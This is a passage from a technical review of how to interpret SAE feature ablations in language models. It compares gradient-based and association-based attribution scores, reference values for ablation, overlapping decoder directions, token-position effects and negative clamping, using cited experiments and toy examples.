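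Another option is to correct the straight-line estimate for curvature. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, do this with one more backward pass. For zeroing, the corrected estimate of the loss is

$$m(a) - m(0) \approx a\,m'(a) - \tfrac{1}{2}a^2\,m''(a)$$

They tested it on five model families with between 124 million and 9 billion parameters. A version that takes several steps was at least as accurate as integrated gradients and needed much less computation. But the single-step correction would not help in either toy case, because both functions are straight lines around $a = 5$. Their curvature there is zero, which gives no sign of the bend at lower values of $a$.

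Large errors may be concentrated in a few components. In GPT-2, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* traces 80% of the error on test prompts to four components. Components with large errors on one set of prompts also tended to have them on another, so a researcher could measure the worst ones exactly and keep the faster estimate for the rest.

### Why association does not determine the effect

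Rankings by association have a more basic problem that a better approximation would not solve. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that data from unedited runs generally cannot determine what an intervention will do, or even whether it will raise or lower the output.

For example, two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, might always have the same activation on natural prompts. The output might equal $x_1$, $x_2$ or $3x_1 - 2x_2$. All three rules give identical outputs on every natural prompt, so no statistic computed from those prompts can distinguish them. But raising $x_1$ alone by one unit changes the output by 1 under the first rule, 0 under the second and 3 under the third. Other rules that give the same outputs on natural prompts could change it by any other amount, positive or negative.

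Their proof extends this to any edit that moves the activations in a direction in which natural prompts do not vary. It covers correlations, differences between class averages, rank tests and probe weights. Such edits seem to be normal in their data. They grouped prompts with the same task, answer and length, and no group they used for testing had more than 11 prompts, so the differences within a group spanned at most 10 directions in a space with thousands of dimensions. For the typical feature, more than 99% of the edit lay outside those directions, for both steering and ablation. The exact share depends on the size of the groups, because a larger sample would vary in more directions. Researchers who have the model's weights can avoid the problem by using the gradient, which measures the response even in directions in which the prompts do not vary.

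Guo and colleagues then ask why a probe's prediction differs from the gradient's. The probe here is a straight line that predicts the answer's log-probability from how far the activation vector at the last token points along the feature's decoder direction. Its slope, times the size of the edit, gives a predicted effect. The gap between this and the gradient estimate is exactly the sum of three terms:

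- The probe fits one slope across many prompts, while the gradient measures the model's sensitivity at each prompt. If the response is curved, the two slopes differ. (Guo and colleagues call this term the Stein residual.)
- Other things change along with the feature on natural prompts, and the probe credits the feature with their effects. The edit changes only the feature. It may also change the feature at tokens that the probe never reads. This is omitted-variable bias, as in regression.
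- The size of an ablation varies from prompt to prompt, and so may the model's sensitivity to it. A prediction based on the two averages ignores any link between them.

For example, if a feature has an activation of 4 and a gradient of 1 on half of the prompts, and both are 0 on the other half, the average activation times the average gradient is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, but the average estimated loss is $(4 \times 1 + 0)/2 = 2$. The last term accounts for this difference. Steering adds the same amount on every prompt, so the term is zero.

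Their experiments used four models, one SAE for each, and tasks ranging from national capitals to two-digit subtraction. They zeroed one feature at a time at every token but the first, kept the reconstruction error, and compared the change in the answer's log-probability with the two predictions:

| Model | Ablations | Right sign, gradient | Right sign, probe | Correlation with effect, gradient | Correlation with effect, probe |
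|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1,795 | 92% | 21% | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10,727 | 91% | 22% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29,180 | 93% | 17% | 0.57 | −0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,782 | 97% | 35% | 0.97 | 0.42 |

The sign figures leave out ablations that had no effect. The probe's figures are worse than chance because Guo and colleagues counted every prediction of zero as a wrong sign, and the probe predicts zero for any feature that never fires at the last token. When they averaged the probe's input over all the prompt's tokens instead, zero predictions nearly disappeared, but the probe still disagreed with the gradient estimate about the sign for 16% to 54% of features, depending on the model and the type of probe. It also still overstated the size of the effect. The probe is therefore a poor guide, though not as poor as the table suggests. In the Gemma models, the gradient estimate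 nearly always had the right sign, but its correlation with the effect was only about 0.6.

In one example, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. FDFI, an association-based method that allows for correlations between features, ranked the model's features for this prompt. Zeroing the top-ranked feature raised the probability to 0.353, while zeroing the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. The gradient predicted both changes closely (0.012 and 0.224 in standardized units, against actual changes of 0.015 and 0.201). Neither ablation changed the model's top answer, even though the second had a clear effect.

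The choice of ranking also affects which features a researcher ablates. Guo and colleagues used gradient-based scores to choose sets of up to ten features on some prompts, then ablated them on others. These sets had larger average effects than sets chosen by correlation, rank test or probe weight in all 28 combinations of model and task. On Gemma-2-9B, the gradient-based sets had an average effect of 2.2 standard deviations of the answer's log-probability, against 0.03 for the sets with the largest probe weights. The gradient-based sets also did better than sets chosen by FDFI in 23 of the 28 combinations, but FDFI did better on average in Gemma-2-2B, and the overall difference could be due to the choice of tasks.

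The gradient's advantage fades as the edit gets larger. In the steering tests, it identified the feature with the largest response per unit of steering in all 28 combinations for a push of one standard deviation along each feature's direction. This fell to 16 when the push matched the feature's highest activation, and to 5 when the push was five times that, compared with about 3 expected from guessing. Ablating a feature to zero never moves it by more than its own activation, so single-feature ablations fall mostly in the range where the estimate still works.

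### A large gradient is not enough

Even the model's gradient can be a poor predictor of what ablating a feature will do if the score leaves out the feature's activation. *Decodability is Not Causality* tests this on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, with prompts that tell the model to give wrong answers to true-or-false questions. It ranks features by how closely their decoder directions match a truth probe and, separately, by the average size of the gradient of the "True" logit minus the "False" logit. Neither ranking takes into account how strongly a feature fires.

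The two rankings share 12 of their top 100 features, where chance would give fewer than one. Ablating 16 shared features flipped the model's answer on 13% of statements, and ablating 54 flipped it on 27%. Ablating features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%. The random features were not matched for how often they fired, so the 1% is a weak baseline. The gap between shared and probe-only features narrowed, to 12.2% against 8.5%, when features were ranked on one half of the statements and ablated on the other.

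The most useful comparison is between different ways of choosing 16 features:

| How the 16 features were chosen | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's output, activation included | 17.6% |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% |
| Closest match to the probe's direction | 6.1% |
| Largest gradient | 5.4% |
| At random | 0.8% |

The features with the largest gradients did no better than those closest to the probe. The paper suggests that some of the high-gradient features may have been nearly inactive or may have pushed the answer the other way. When features were chosen by the probe, also taking their activation into account nearly tripled the effect, bringing it close to the 18.1% that came from removing the probe's entire direction. Removing the 16 features closest to the probe took out 13.9% of the length of the activation vector, compared with 5.7% for the shared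 set, but flipped half as many answers, so a larger edit does not explain the successful sets in general.

The experiment did not test a set of features chosen by gradient times activation, the score that estimates an ablation's effect, so it leaves open how such a set would perform. It is also unclear why features high in both rankings did so well. The paper's explanation is that the overlap keeps only features that are both active and aligned with the probe, but neither ranking measures activity, and the gradient ranking is almost uncorrelated with it (0.07).

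### When attributions explain a probe instead of the model

Other results seem to contradict those of Guo and colleagues. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, found that attribution methods agree with one another but agree poorly with the effects of interventions. They compared integrated gradients, the single-gradient score and SHAP, which averages a feature's contribution over different combinations of the other features. They tested these methods on movie-review sentences, using GPT-2 small and an SAE with 32,768 features at layer 7.

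For a small neural-network probe with 116 features as input, the three methods' rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80. To measure the features' effects, Xie and Al-Moubayed edited them inside GPT-2 and recorded its logit for "wonderful" minus its logit for "awful". When they steered each of the 116 features at the last token, the correlation between the size of the score and the size of the effect was 0.20 to 0.28. The correlation between signed scores and signed effects was −0.16 to −0.03, which was not distinguishable from zero.

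Their evidence on ablation is more limited. In a test with 20 features, the scores for the same probe had correlations of −0.07 to 0.19 with the size of the effect, but a test this small could easily miss a moderate correlation. They also ablated features in 100 individual sentences. Among features active in the sentence, the average correlation between the sentence's own SHAP scores and the effects was 0.08 for the neural-network probe and 0.20 for a linear one.

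Most of the conflict with Guo and colleagues disappears because the two sets of scores explain the outputs of different models. Guo and colleagues took the gradient of the language model's own log-probability. Xie and Al-Moubayed took gradients of the probe, which they had trained to predict whether a review was positive. The probe learned from human labels and activations on natural text, and it contains no information about what GPT-2's later layers do with a feature. So although two of the three methods use gradients, all three are only measures of association when used to predict GPT-2's behaviour, and the argument about $x_1$ and $x_2$ applies to them. The three methods can also be expected to agree with one another because they all explain the same probe, and for a linear probe they are algebraically identical.

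The way they averaged the scores probably adds to the mismatch. For the linear probe, a feature's overall score is

$$\Phi_j = w_j\,(\bar{x}_j - \mu_j)$$

where $w_j$ is the probe weight, $\bar{x}_j$ is the feature's mean activation over the test sentences, and $\mu_j$ is its mean over 100 background sentences. Both sets of sentences come from the same dataset, so the difference between the means should be mostly chance, and the sign of the score with it. The results fit this explanation. The plain probe weight had a correlation of 0.41 with the direction of the steering effect, while the averaged scores had one of −0.05.

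Still, Xie and Al-Moubayed did not test whether the choice of output caused the poor agreement, and their experiment differs from that of Guo and colleagues in other ways. For example, they ablated features at every token but computed the scores for only the last one. Their measure was also noisy. When they deleted the only sentiment word from a sentence, the logit difference moved in the expected direction 77% of the time. A direct test would keep their sentences, features and edits, but replace the probe's gradient with the gradient of GPT-2's "wonderful" logit minus its "awful" logit. If the scores then predicted the effects, that would show that using the probe had caused the poor agreement.

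Xie and Al-Moubayed also tested whether the scores could pick out the features whose activations had changed between two sentences that differed by a single edit. The scores did this fairly well when the edit added a short clause such as "it was wonderful" (0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but barely better than chance when it deleted a sentiment word (0.52). They suspect that a deletion spreads its effect over many features, changing each too little to detect.

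### Which change in the output?

A ranking can also be accurate about one measure and useless for another. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, predicts how far an edit will move the model's whole distribution over next tokens. The usual measure of that distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the distribution does not change at all. Since zero is also its minimum, the divergence has no straight-line term for small edits, and the estimate is quadratic:

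$$\text{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} G\,\delta, \qquad \delta = -a_i d_i$$

Here $\delta$ is the change that zeroing feature $i$ makes to the activation vector, and the matrix $G$ measures how sensitive the next-token distribution is to changes in each direction. Picozzi calls this estimate the Fisher cost.

In 303 ablations of single active features in Pythia-410M, the Fisher cost ranked the features in almost the same order as the actual divergence did, with a rank correlation of 0.997. Activation size alone had a rank correlation of 0.896. So among active features, those that fire more strongly usually disturb the output more, but they do not necessarily affect the answer in question. In the "Turkish" example, the edit that removed the top-ranked feature was four times as large as the other edit and had far less effect on the answer.

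Picozzi also tried to predict what share of the total change in probability would fall on one chosen token. Squaring the gradient estimate for that token and dividing by the Fisher cost gave a correlation of 0.935 with the actual share, compared with 0.506 for attribution patching. But attribution patching was better at predicting the size of the effect on the token, which is what it estimates. Ranking by attribution patching is therefore better for predicting whether the logit difference will drop, and ranking by the ratio is better for finding an ablation that leaves the rest of the output alone.

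One can also choose features by their decoder directions, without running any prompts. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, apply the final normalization to each decoder direction and multiply the result by the model's unembedding matrix. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, which estimates how much the feature would raise that token's logit if it acted directly on the output. They keep the features whose scores are concentrated on a few related tokens, such as "cold", "ice" and "freezer".

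They then ablated 100 such features per layer in several layers of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, and measured the change in the logit of each feature's own top token. They paired each feature with a control feature that fired at the same position and had a decoder direction of similar size. Ablating the feature had a larger effect than ablating its control in 88% to 100% of pairs. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 logits, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls.

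These effects are large, but Liu and Deng measured them under favorable conditions. They tested each feature on the prompt where it fires most strongly and on the token its decoder favors most, which need not be a correct answer. The method also covers only some features, on average about a quarter of those in the Gemma models and almost none in Llama's early layers. Many others act through later layers, for instance by changing which tokens the next layer's attention heads attend to. The decoder score misses these indirect effects, whereas a gradient from the output includes every path through the model, though only as a linear approximation.

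### What to expect from each ranking

A ranking gives a reason to expect an effect if it combines the model's own response with the change that the ablation makes. Rankings by association can still find features that matter: Hoang and colleagues chose theirs by when they fired, and removing them cut accuracy by up to 82 points. But a high position in such a ranking says little about the size of the effect, so a weak result needs no special explanation. This includes Munigety's name features, ranked by how selectively they fired. What an unchanged output should lead one to check depends on the ranking:

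| Ranking | What it estimates | What to check if the output does not change |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation or probe weight | How well the feature tracks the answer on natural prompts | Whether the model's own gradient predicted any effect |
| Gradient alone | The effect of a small push of fixed size | Whether the features were active where the edit took place |
| Gradient × change in activation | The effect of this ablation, if the response is a straight line | Whether the response has a threshold, using integrated gradients |
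| Integrated gradients, one feature at a time | The effect of this ablation | Whether the two runs used the same tokens, reference value and measure |
| Fisher cost | The change in the whole next-token distribution | Whether the change fell on other tokens |
| Decoder direction times unembedding | The direct effect on particular tokens | Whether those tokens' logits changed |

### Why predictions for single features may not add up

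Most ablation tests remove several features at once, and researchers often predict the result by adding up the individual scores. That can fail even when every individual score is exactly right. Consider two ways in which an output might depend on features $a$ and $b$:

| | $m = \min(a + b, 2)$, with $a = b = 2$ | $m = ab$, with $a = b = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted loss from zeroing either one | 0 | 1 |
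| Actual loss from zeroing either one | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of the two predictions | 0 | 2 |
| Actual loss from zeroing both | 2 | 1 |

The left column shows the OR pattern from the earlier toy example, and the right column shows the AND pattern. The sum of the predictions is too low for OR and too high for AND. Integrated gradients computed for each feature separately would have the same problem, since they match the single-ablation effects exactly.

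Guo and colleagues found a real example in which the summed predictions had the wrong sign. They ablated two sets of ten features in Gemma-2-9B on the prompt "Italy's most widely spoken language is". The summed predictions for the two sets were increases of 0.18 and 0.32 standardized units in the log-probability of "Italian", but it fell by 0.14 and 0.07. The effects of the single features they tested on the same prompt were close to the predictions. For similar prompts about Turkey and Lebanon, the sums had the right sign and roughly the right size.

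The error in a set prediction can come from interactions between features, but also from the size of the edit, because a larger edit takes each feature's response further from a straight line. On the Italian prompt, the set edits were five to six times as large as the edit for one of the single features. Guo and colleagues had expected interactions to account for most of the error in their set predictions, but this was true in only one of the four models, Gemma-2-9B.

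Even when feature effects are additive, removing a set can change the output less than expected because positive and negative effects cancel. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, the share of flipped answers rose to a peak of 31% with 96 of the shared features removed, then fell to 10% with all 126 removed. The average logit difference between "True" and "False" fell from 2.28 to 0.10, then rose to 1.87. The paper's explanation is that the lowest-ranked features pushed the answer the other way, so removing them undid part of the earlier effect. Both of the paper's rankings ignore the sign of the score, which makes such cancellation likely. Guo and colleagues reduced the risk by choosing sets based on the magnitude of their summed signed scores.

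Single-feature scores cannot replace testing combinations of features. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) notes that a complete causal account of $n$ components would require interventions on all $2^n$ subsets, which is 1,024 runs for ten features and more than a million for twenty. A check that needs fewer runs is to ablate growing sets of features, added in order of their signed scores, and compare each measured loss with the running sum of the scores. The single-feature scores stop being reliable at the set size where the two diverge.

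## What is removed when a feature is ablated

Researchers use the word "ablation" for several different edits, and even a perfect attribution score predicts the effect of only one of them. Depending on how it is done, an ablation may remove less than the researcher intended, remove nothing, or add a signal that was not there before.

Changing a feature's activation from $a_i$ to a reference value $r$ turns the activation vector $x$ into

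$$x' = x + (r - a_i)\,d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the feature's decoder direction. With $r = 0$, this subtracts $a_i d_i$. The other features, the bias and the reconstruction error all stay as they were.

### Subtracting from the original or editing the reconstruction

There are two common ways to zero a feature. One is to subtract its contribution from the original vector, which gives $x - a_i d_i$. The other is to replace the original vector with an edited reconstruction, $\hat{x} - a_i d_i$, which lacks both the feature's contribution and the reconstruction error $\varepsilon$.

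The toy SAE from the background section shows why this matters. Its third feature contributes $(0.6, 0.8)$ to the activation vector. Let the output measure be the first coordinate minus the second:

| Vector passed to the later layers | Coordinates | Output measure |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (2.8, 0.8) | 2.0 |
| Original minus the feature | (2.2, 0.0) | 2.2 |
| Reconstruction | (2.7, 0.9) | 1.8 |
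| Reconstruction minus the feature | (2.1, 0.1) | 2.0 |

Removing the feature raises the measure by 0.2 in both cases when each edited vector is compared with its own unedited version. Dropping the error lowers the measure by 0.2, which cancels the effect of removing the feature, so the edited reconstruction and the original both give 2.0. A researcher who compared those two would wrongly conclude that the feature had no effect. With other numbers, the same mistake could make an irrelevant feature seem important.

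In real models, the unedited reconstruction can differ greatly from the original activations. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on activations from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and report only that the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. Marks and colleagues found that removing the reconstruction errors of their residual stream SAEs severely disrupted Pythia-70M, while removing the errors for attention and MLP outputs did less damage.

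The errors also add up if one replaces several layers. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns to reproduce the outputs of a model's MLP layers. They tested it on prompts that an 18-layer model got right with less than 80% confidence. When they replaced the outputs of every MLP layer with the transcoder's, the most likely next token stayed the same on only 50% of these prompts, even though no feature had been ablated.

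Even with the right baseline, the two methods can disagree because they remove the feature from different starting points. Suppose a later component is on only when the measure in the table exceeds 1.9. Subtracting the feature from the original vector moves the measure from 2.0 to 2.2, so the component stays on. Subtracting it from the reconstruction moves the measure from 1.8 to 2.0, so the component switches on. Only the first result shows the effect of removing the feature from the model as it normally runs.

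### Choosing the reference value

Zero is only one possible reference value. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compare it with several others, which apply to attention heads and whole layers as well as to SAE features:

| Ablation | Reference value | Question it answers | When it creates an unusual state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | What if this component had contributed nothing? | When the component is never at zero in normal use |
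| Mean | Average over a set of prompts | What if it did not distinguish between these prompts? | When the average lies between the values it really takes |
| Resample | Its value on another prompt, chosen at random | What if it carried information about the wrong prompt? | When that value conflicts with the rest of the prompt |
| Counterfactual | Its value on a matched prompt that lacks the relevant detail | What if it did not reflect this detail? | When the two prompts are poorly matched |
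| Optimal | The constant that does least damage on average | How well could the model do without information from this component? | When every constant conflicts with some of the prompts |

For optimal ablation, the reference value is

$$r^* = \arg\min_r \; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(M(x \mid a_i = r),\, M(x)\big)$$

where $M(x)$ is the model's normal output on prompt $x$, $M(x \mid a_i = r)$ is its output after the edit, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart they are. No other value chosen without looking at the prompt can have a lower average loss. This includes random values, because their average loss is just an average over constants, none of which does better than $r^*$. There is no formula for $r^*$, so researchers search for it by gradient descent. The benchmark *MIB* (2025) starts from the component's mean and takes up to 1,000 steps, with a loss based on predicting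 the text rather than on matching the original model.

Li and Janson give two reasons why an ablation can make a model worse. The first is deletion, where later layers lose information they needed. They call the second spoofing, where the replacement value misleads later layers. This value may make the model treat the prompt as a different one, or create a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all delete everything the component would have conveyed about the prompt, so any damage beyond that of optimal ablation must come from spoofing.

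They measured the difference on the IOI task in GPT-2 small by ablating attention heads and MLP layers. For the median component, the loss from optimal ablation was 11% of the loss from zeroing, 18% of the loss from resampling and 33% of the loss from mean ablation. So most of the damage from zeroing these components did not come from lost information. Optimal ablation also ranked the components most similarly to counterfactual ablation (a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for zeroing).

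These figures probably exaggerate the problem for SAE features. An attention head's output is almost never exactly zero, but an SAE feature is inactive at most tokens, so zero is an ordinary value for it. The zero is unusual only in combination with the values of the other features. For example, if a researcher zeroes an apostrophe feature at an apostrophe, the other features there still reflect the apostrophe.

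The mean can be the stranger choice for a feature. Take one that has an activation of 4 on half of the prompts and 0 on the rest:

| Ablation | New value where it was 4 | New value where it was 0 | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Mean | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Resample | 4 or 0 | 0 or 4 | 8 |

Mean ablation makes the smallest average squared change to the feature's value, so the mean would be the optimal constant if the loss were equal to that change. But the feature never takes its mean value of 2 in normal use, and on the half of the prompts where it is inactive, mean ablation adds a signal. If a later component responds in the same way to any activation above 1, mean ablation leaves its response unchanged on prompts where the feature was active and switches it on for the rest, whereas zeroing the feature would switch it off.

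The result also depends on which prompts go into the mean. Marks and colleagues average each feature over prompts from the task, separately for each token position. They point out that a model with everything averaged this way still has information about the task, but not about the specific prompt. An unchanged output after mean ablation may therefore show only that the feature does the same thing on every prompt in the set.

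Zero and mean ablation can support opposite conclusions. In layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a feature from a 16,000-feature SAE fires when a word or phrase occurs a second time. Zeroing the output of attention head 3 in that layer lowers the feature's activation by 57%, which suggests this head drives the feature. Replacing the head's output with its mean raises the activation by 7%, and no other head in the layer changes it by more than about 14%.

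The 57% may be mostly spoofing, because this head never output zero in training. But the mean ablation may also be misleading. The mean came from 2,000 prompts that all contained a repetition, so the head's average output could itself signal that something has been repeated. Taking the mean over ordinary text would help distinguish these explanations. If the feature's activation then dropped sharply, the first mean probably preserved the signal.

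### Zeroing a feature does not clear its direction

Decoder directions in an SAE usually overlap, because there are many more features than dimensions. Suppose that two features have unit-length directions $d_1$ and $d_2$ with a cosine similarity of 0.6, and activations of 3 and 4. Leaving out the bias and the error, the activation vector is $x = 3d_1 + 4d_2$, and its projection on the first direction is

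$$d_1 \cdot x = 3 + 4 \times 0.6 = 5.4$$

Zeroing the first feature removes the 3 but leaves the 2.4 that comes from the second feature. A later component that reads the activation vector along $d_1$ still gets 44% of its original signal. If that component responds the same way to any signal above 2, its output will not change.

To clear the direction completely, one has to project it out:

$$x' = x - (d_1 \cdot x)\,d_1$$

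This removes 5.4 units of $d_1$ instead of 3, which also affects what later layers can read along $d_2$:

| | Projection on $d_1$ | Projection on $d_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 5.4 | 5.8 |
| First feature zeroed | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| First direction projected out | 0 | 2.56 |

Zeroing tests the contribution that the SAE assigns to one feature, while projecting out tests everything along that feature's direction, whatever its source. If only projecting out changes the output, the reason might be that it removes the 2.4 along $d_1$ that zeroing leaves in place, or that it removes more along $d_2$. To distinguish these, one could set the projection on $d_1$ to 0 but keep the projection on $d_2$ at 4.0. Within these two directions, this third edit would differ from zeroing only along $d_1$.

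With many features, the projection that remains after zeroing feature $i$ is

$$d_i \cdot x' = \sum_{j \neq i} a_j\,(d_i \cdot d_j) + d_i \cdot (b + \varepsilon)$$

so the bias and the reconstruction error can contribute too. Some of these terms may be negative. If the cosine in the example were −0.6, the projection on $d_1$ would go from 0.6 to −2.4, and zeroing the feature would reverse the signal instead of weakening it.

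This may be why, in *Decodability is Not Causality*, zeroing the 16 features closest to a truth probe's direction flipped only about a third as many answers as removing the direction itself. Features that were less aligned with the direction but fired more strongly presumably still supplied much of the signal.

### Editing the right tokens

Ablating a feature only at the last token leaves the activation vectors at all earlier tokens unchanged, so an attention head in a later layer can copy the same information to the last token again.

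Imagine that a feature represents the name "Mary" at the token where the name occurs. A head in layer 6 copies this information to the last token, and a head in layer 10 does so again. Each copy adds 2 to the logit difference. A researcher who removes the information after layer 8 would get these results:

| Tokens edited after layer 8 | From the layer 6 head | From the layer 10 head | Logit difference |
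|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Last token | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| "Mary" | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

By layer 8, the last token has received the first copy but not the second. Editing only the name at that layer therefore leaves the first copy in place, and editing only the last token does not remove the second, which arrives later.

Munigety's experiment on GPT-2 small may have had this problem. It removed name features at layer 9 from the last token only, but the IOI mechanism that Wang and colleagues found includes a head in layer 10 that copies the name directly from the name's own token. Repeating the ablation while preventing heads in later layers from attending to the names would test how much this matters. If the model then failed, that would mean information arriving after the edit had kept the answer correct.

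A feature may also need to be ablated at a token far from the output it affects. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a couplet whose first line ends with "grab it" and whose second ends with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features and added one for "green" at each token in turn. The edit changed the final word only when they made it at the line break, so editing only the token just before "rabbit" would have missed the effect.

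A ranking of features does not always specify the token positions at which to ablate them. When prompts follow a fixed template, Marks and colleagues treat the same feature at two positions as two separate nodes. For other text, they add up a feature's estimated effects over all positions. This summed score predicts the result of ablating the feature at every token, so ablating it only at the last token does not test the score. When the model generates several tokens, the researcher also has to repeat the ablation at each new token, or the feature will be active again there.

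### Ablating a feature that was not active

Zeroing a feature that is already at zero changes nothing, as in the IOI test that edited only the answer position. In the SAEs of Templeton and colleagues, fewer than 300 features were active per token on average, which is less than one in 100,000 for the largest SAE, with 34 million features. About 65% of that SAE's features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

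Researchers are most likely to ablate inactive features when they choose features by decoder direction or by scores averaged over other prompts. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* measures this risk in a toy network whose true features are known. The network represents 22 features in eight dimensions, and the paper trains two 128-feature TopK SAEs on it. The good SAE keeps the four strongest features for each input, and the deliberately degraded one keeps 13.

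The audit matches each true feature to the SAE feature with the closest decoder direction. It then zeroes that SAE feature on inputs where only the true feature is present, and compares the result with the unedited reconstruction. In the degraded SAE, 17 of the 22 ablations had no effect, compared with 2 of 22 in the good one. In those cases the matched feature had never fired on the test inputs, so zeroing it changed nothing.

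Only one of the 17 features had passed a standard test of a good match, a cosine similarity of at least 0.90, although the paper's abstract describes all 17 as having passed it. When the audit retrained both SAEs under stricter controls, 18 of the degraded SAE's matches reached 0.90, and three of those (17%) never fired. All 22 of the good SAE's matches reached 0.90, and two (9%) never fired. The difference of one feature is too small to show that the degraded SAE was worse in this respect.

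The close matches that never fired arose because the toy network had stored some pairs of features in opposite directions, and the SAE had learned a single feature for each pair. SAE activations cannot be negative, so this feature fired for the first member of the pair and stayed at zero for the second. When the audit added a negative multiple of the decoder direction, the output for the second member rose by 143 to 310 times the average change in the other outputs. Ablating the SAE feature therefore had no effect on inputs containing the second member, even though the network responded to the direction.

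The same audit tried 83 concepts on a published SAE for GPT-2 small. Only seven had a matching feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5, and one of those features never fired on its concept. Seven matches are too few to estimate how often this happens in real models. The problem is easy to detect, because running the encoder once on the test prompts shows which features are active at which tokens.

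Replacing an inactive feature's value with its mean adds the feature at its average strength, so it does have an effect. A feature can also matter because it is inactive. Ameisen and colleagues describe features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that promote declining to answer, which other features suppress when the question is about something the model knows. The model answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because these features are off. Switching them on can reveal this, but zeroing them cannot because they are already at zero.

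### Clamping features below zero

Some researchers respond to weak ablations by making a stronger edit. Ameisen and colleagues build attribution graphs, which map how the features active on one prompt influence each other and the output. They then test a graph by multiplying the activations of a group of related features by some factor $M$. For a single feature that writes to one layer, the edit is

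$$x' = x + (M - 1)\,a_i d_i$$

Setting $M = 0$ is ordinary ablation. They usually set $M = -1$, which subtracts twice the feature's contribution, and sometimes use a more negative value. They explain that clamping features to zero often doesn't change the model's output meaningfully.

In one test, the 18-layer model completes the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group" with "DAG". One group, containing a single feature, promotes acronyms with an A in second place. Setting this feature to −1 times its value had only a minor effect on the output. A larger effect appeared at −5 times, which subtracts six times the feature's normal contribution. Ameisen and colleagues attribute the weak effect partly to the group's small size (the group for an initial D has six features) and partly to its indirect influence on the output.

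They suspect that such strong edits are necessary because their interventions capture the mechanism incompletely. A cross-layer transcoder feature writes to many layers, and adding its change at each one could count the same effect twice. So they calculate the edited MLP outputs for a range of layers in advance and hold them fixed, which prevents the edit from having indirect effects within that range. They also keep the attention patterns from the normal run, so the edit cannot change which tokens the model attends to. But they choose the range of layers with the largest effect on the output, which makes the results look stronger than those for a typical range.

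Overlapping directions are another possible reason. In the example with activations of 3 and 4, the projection on $d_1$ is 2.4 after ordinary ablation, zero at $M = -0.8$, and −0.6 at $M = -1$. A negative clamp can therefore cancel signals from other features, so its effect no longer measures what the clamped feature contributed.

The strongest evidence from these experiments is that the changes in output are specific, which would be unlikely if the edits merely damaged the model. On a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues clamped the Dallas features to a negative multiple of their original activation, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model gave other state capitals. When they clamped the features for naming a capital instead, the model gave answers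 that were not capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California ones, it answered "Sacramento".

Some mistakes are harder to interpret than others. For 36 + 59, suppressing the features for the final 6 made Claude 3.5 Haiku answer 98, which ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should give an answer ending in 2, as 6 + 6 does, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the exact numbers.

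The effects on other features need more cautious interpretation than the effects on the output. With attention patterns fixed, one feature's direct effect on another is nearly certain to match the graph, because the graph and the edit use the same weights. A more informative test is whether the effect continues through further features to the output. In a separate check on 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs and compared its effects on later features with the graph's predictions. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graphs predicted the relative size of these effects fairly well, although some of that agreement is built into the method.

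A feature's activation never falls below zero, so clamping it to a negative value puts the model in a state that the feature cannot produce. The effects of negative clamping therefore don't show that the clamped features are necessary. Negative clamping is similar to steering with values above a feature's normal range, which had a much larger effect in Che and Li's experiment than steering with values within that range.

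If zeroing a feature leaves the answer unchanged but clamping it to −1 times its value changes the answer, the feature's contribution may be too small to decide the answer alone. In that case, zeroing it should already lower the logit difference. If other features are maintaining the signal along the same direction, projecting out that direction should also change the answer. If clamping changes the answer only because the edit is large enough to disrupt the model, subtracting twice the contribution of random features that fire about as strongly should change the answer about as often.

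## The same information carried elsewhere

An ablation that removes everything a feature contributes can still leave the output unchanged if the model holds the same information elsewhere. The copy might be in another SAE feature at the same token, at another token, in another layer, or in the part of the activation vector that the SAE does not reconstruct. These copies exist before the ablation, unlike the changes that later layers make in response to it.

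### Four carriers and one readout

Suppose that four carriers each add 1 to a signal $s$: the feature that a researcher wants to ablate, a related feature at the same token, a copy at another token, and part of the reconstruction error. A later component responds to the signal until it reaches 2 and then saturates, so the logit difference is

$$m = 2\min(s, 2) - 1$$

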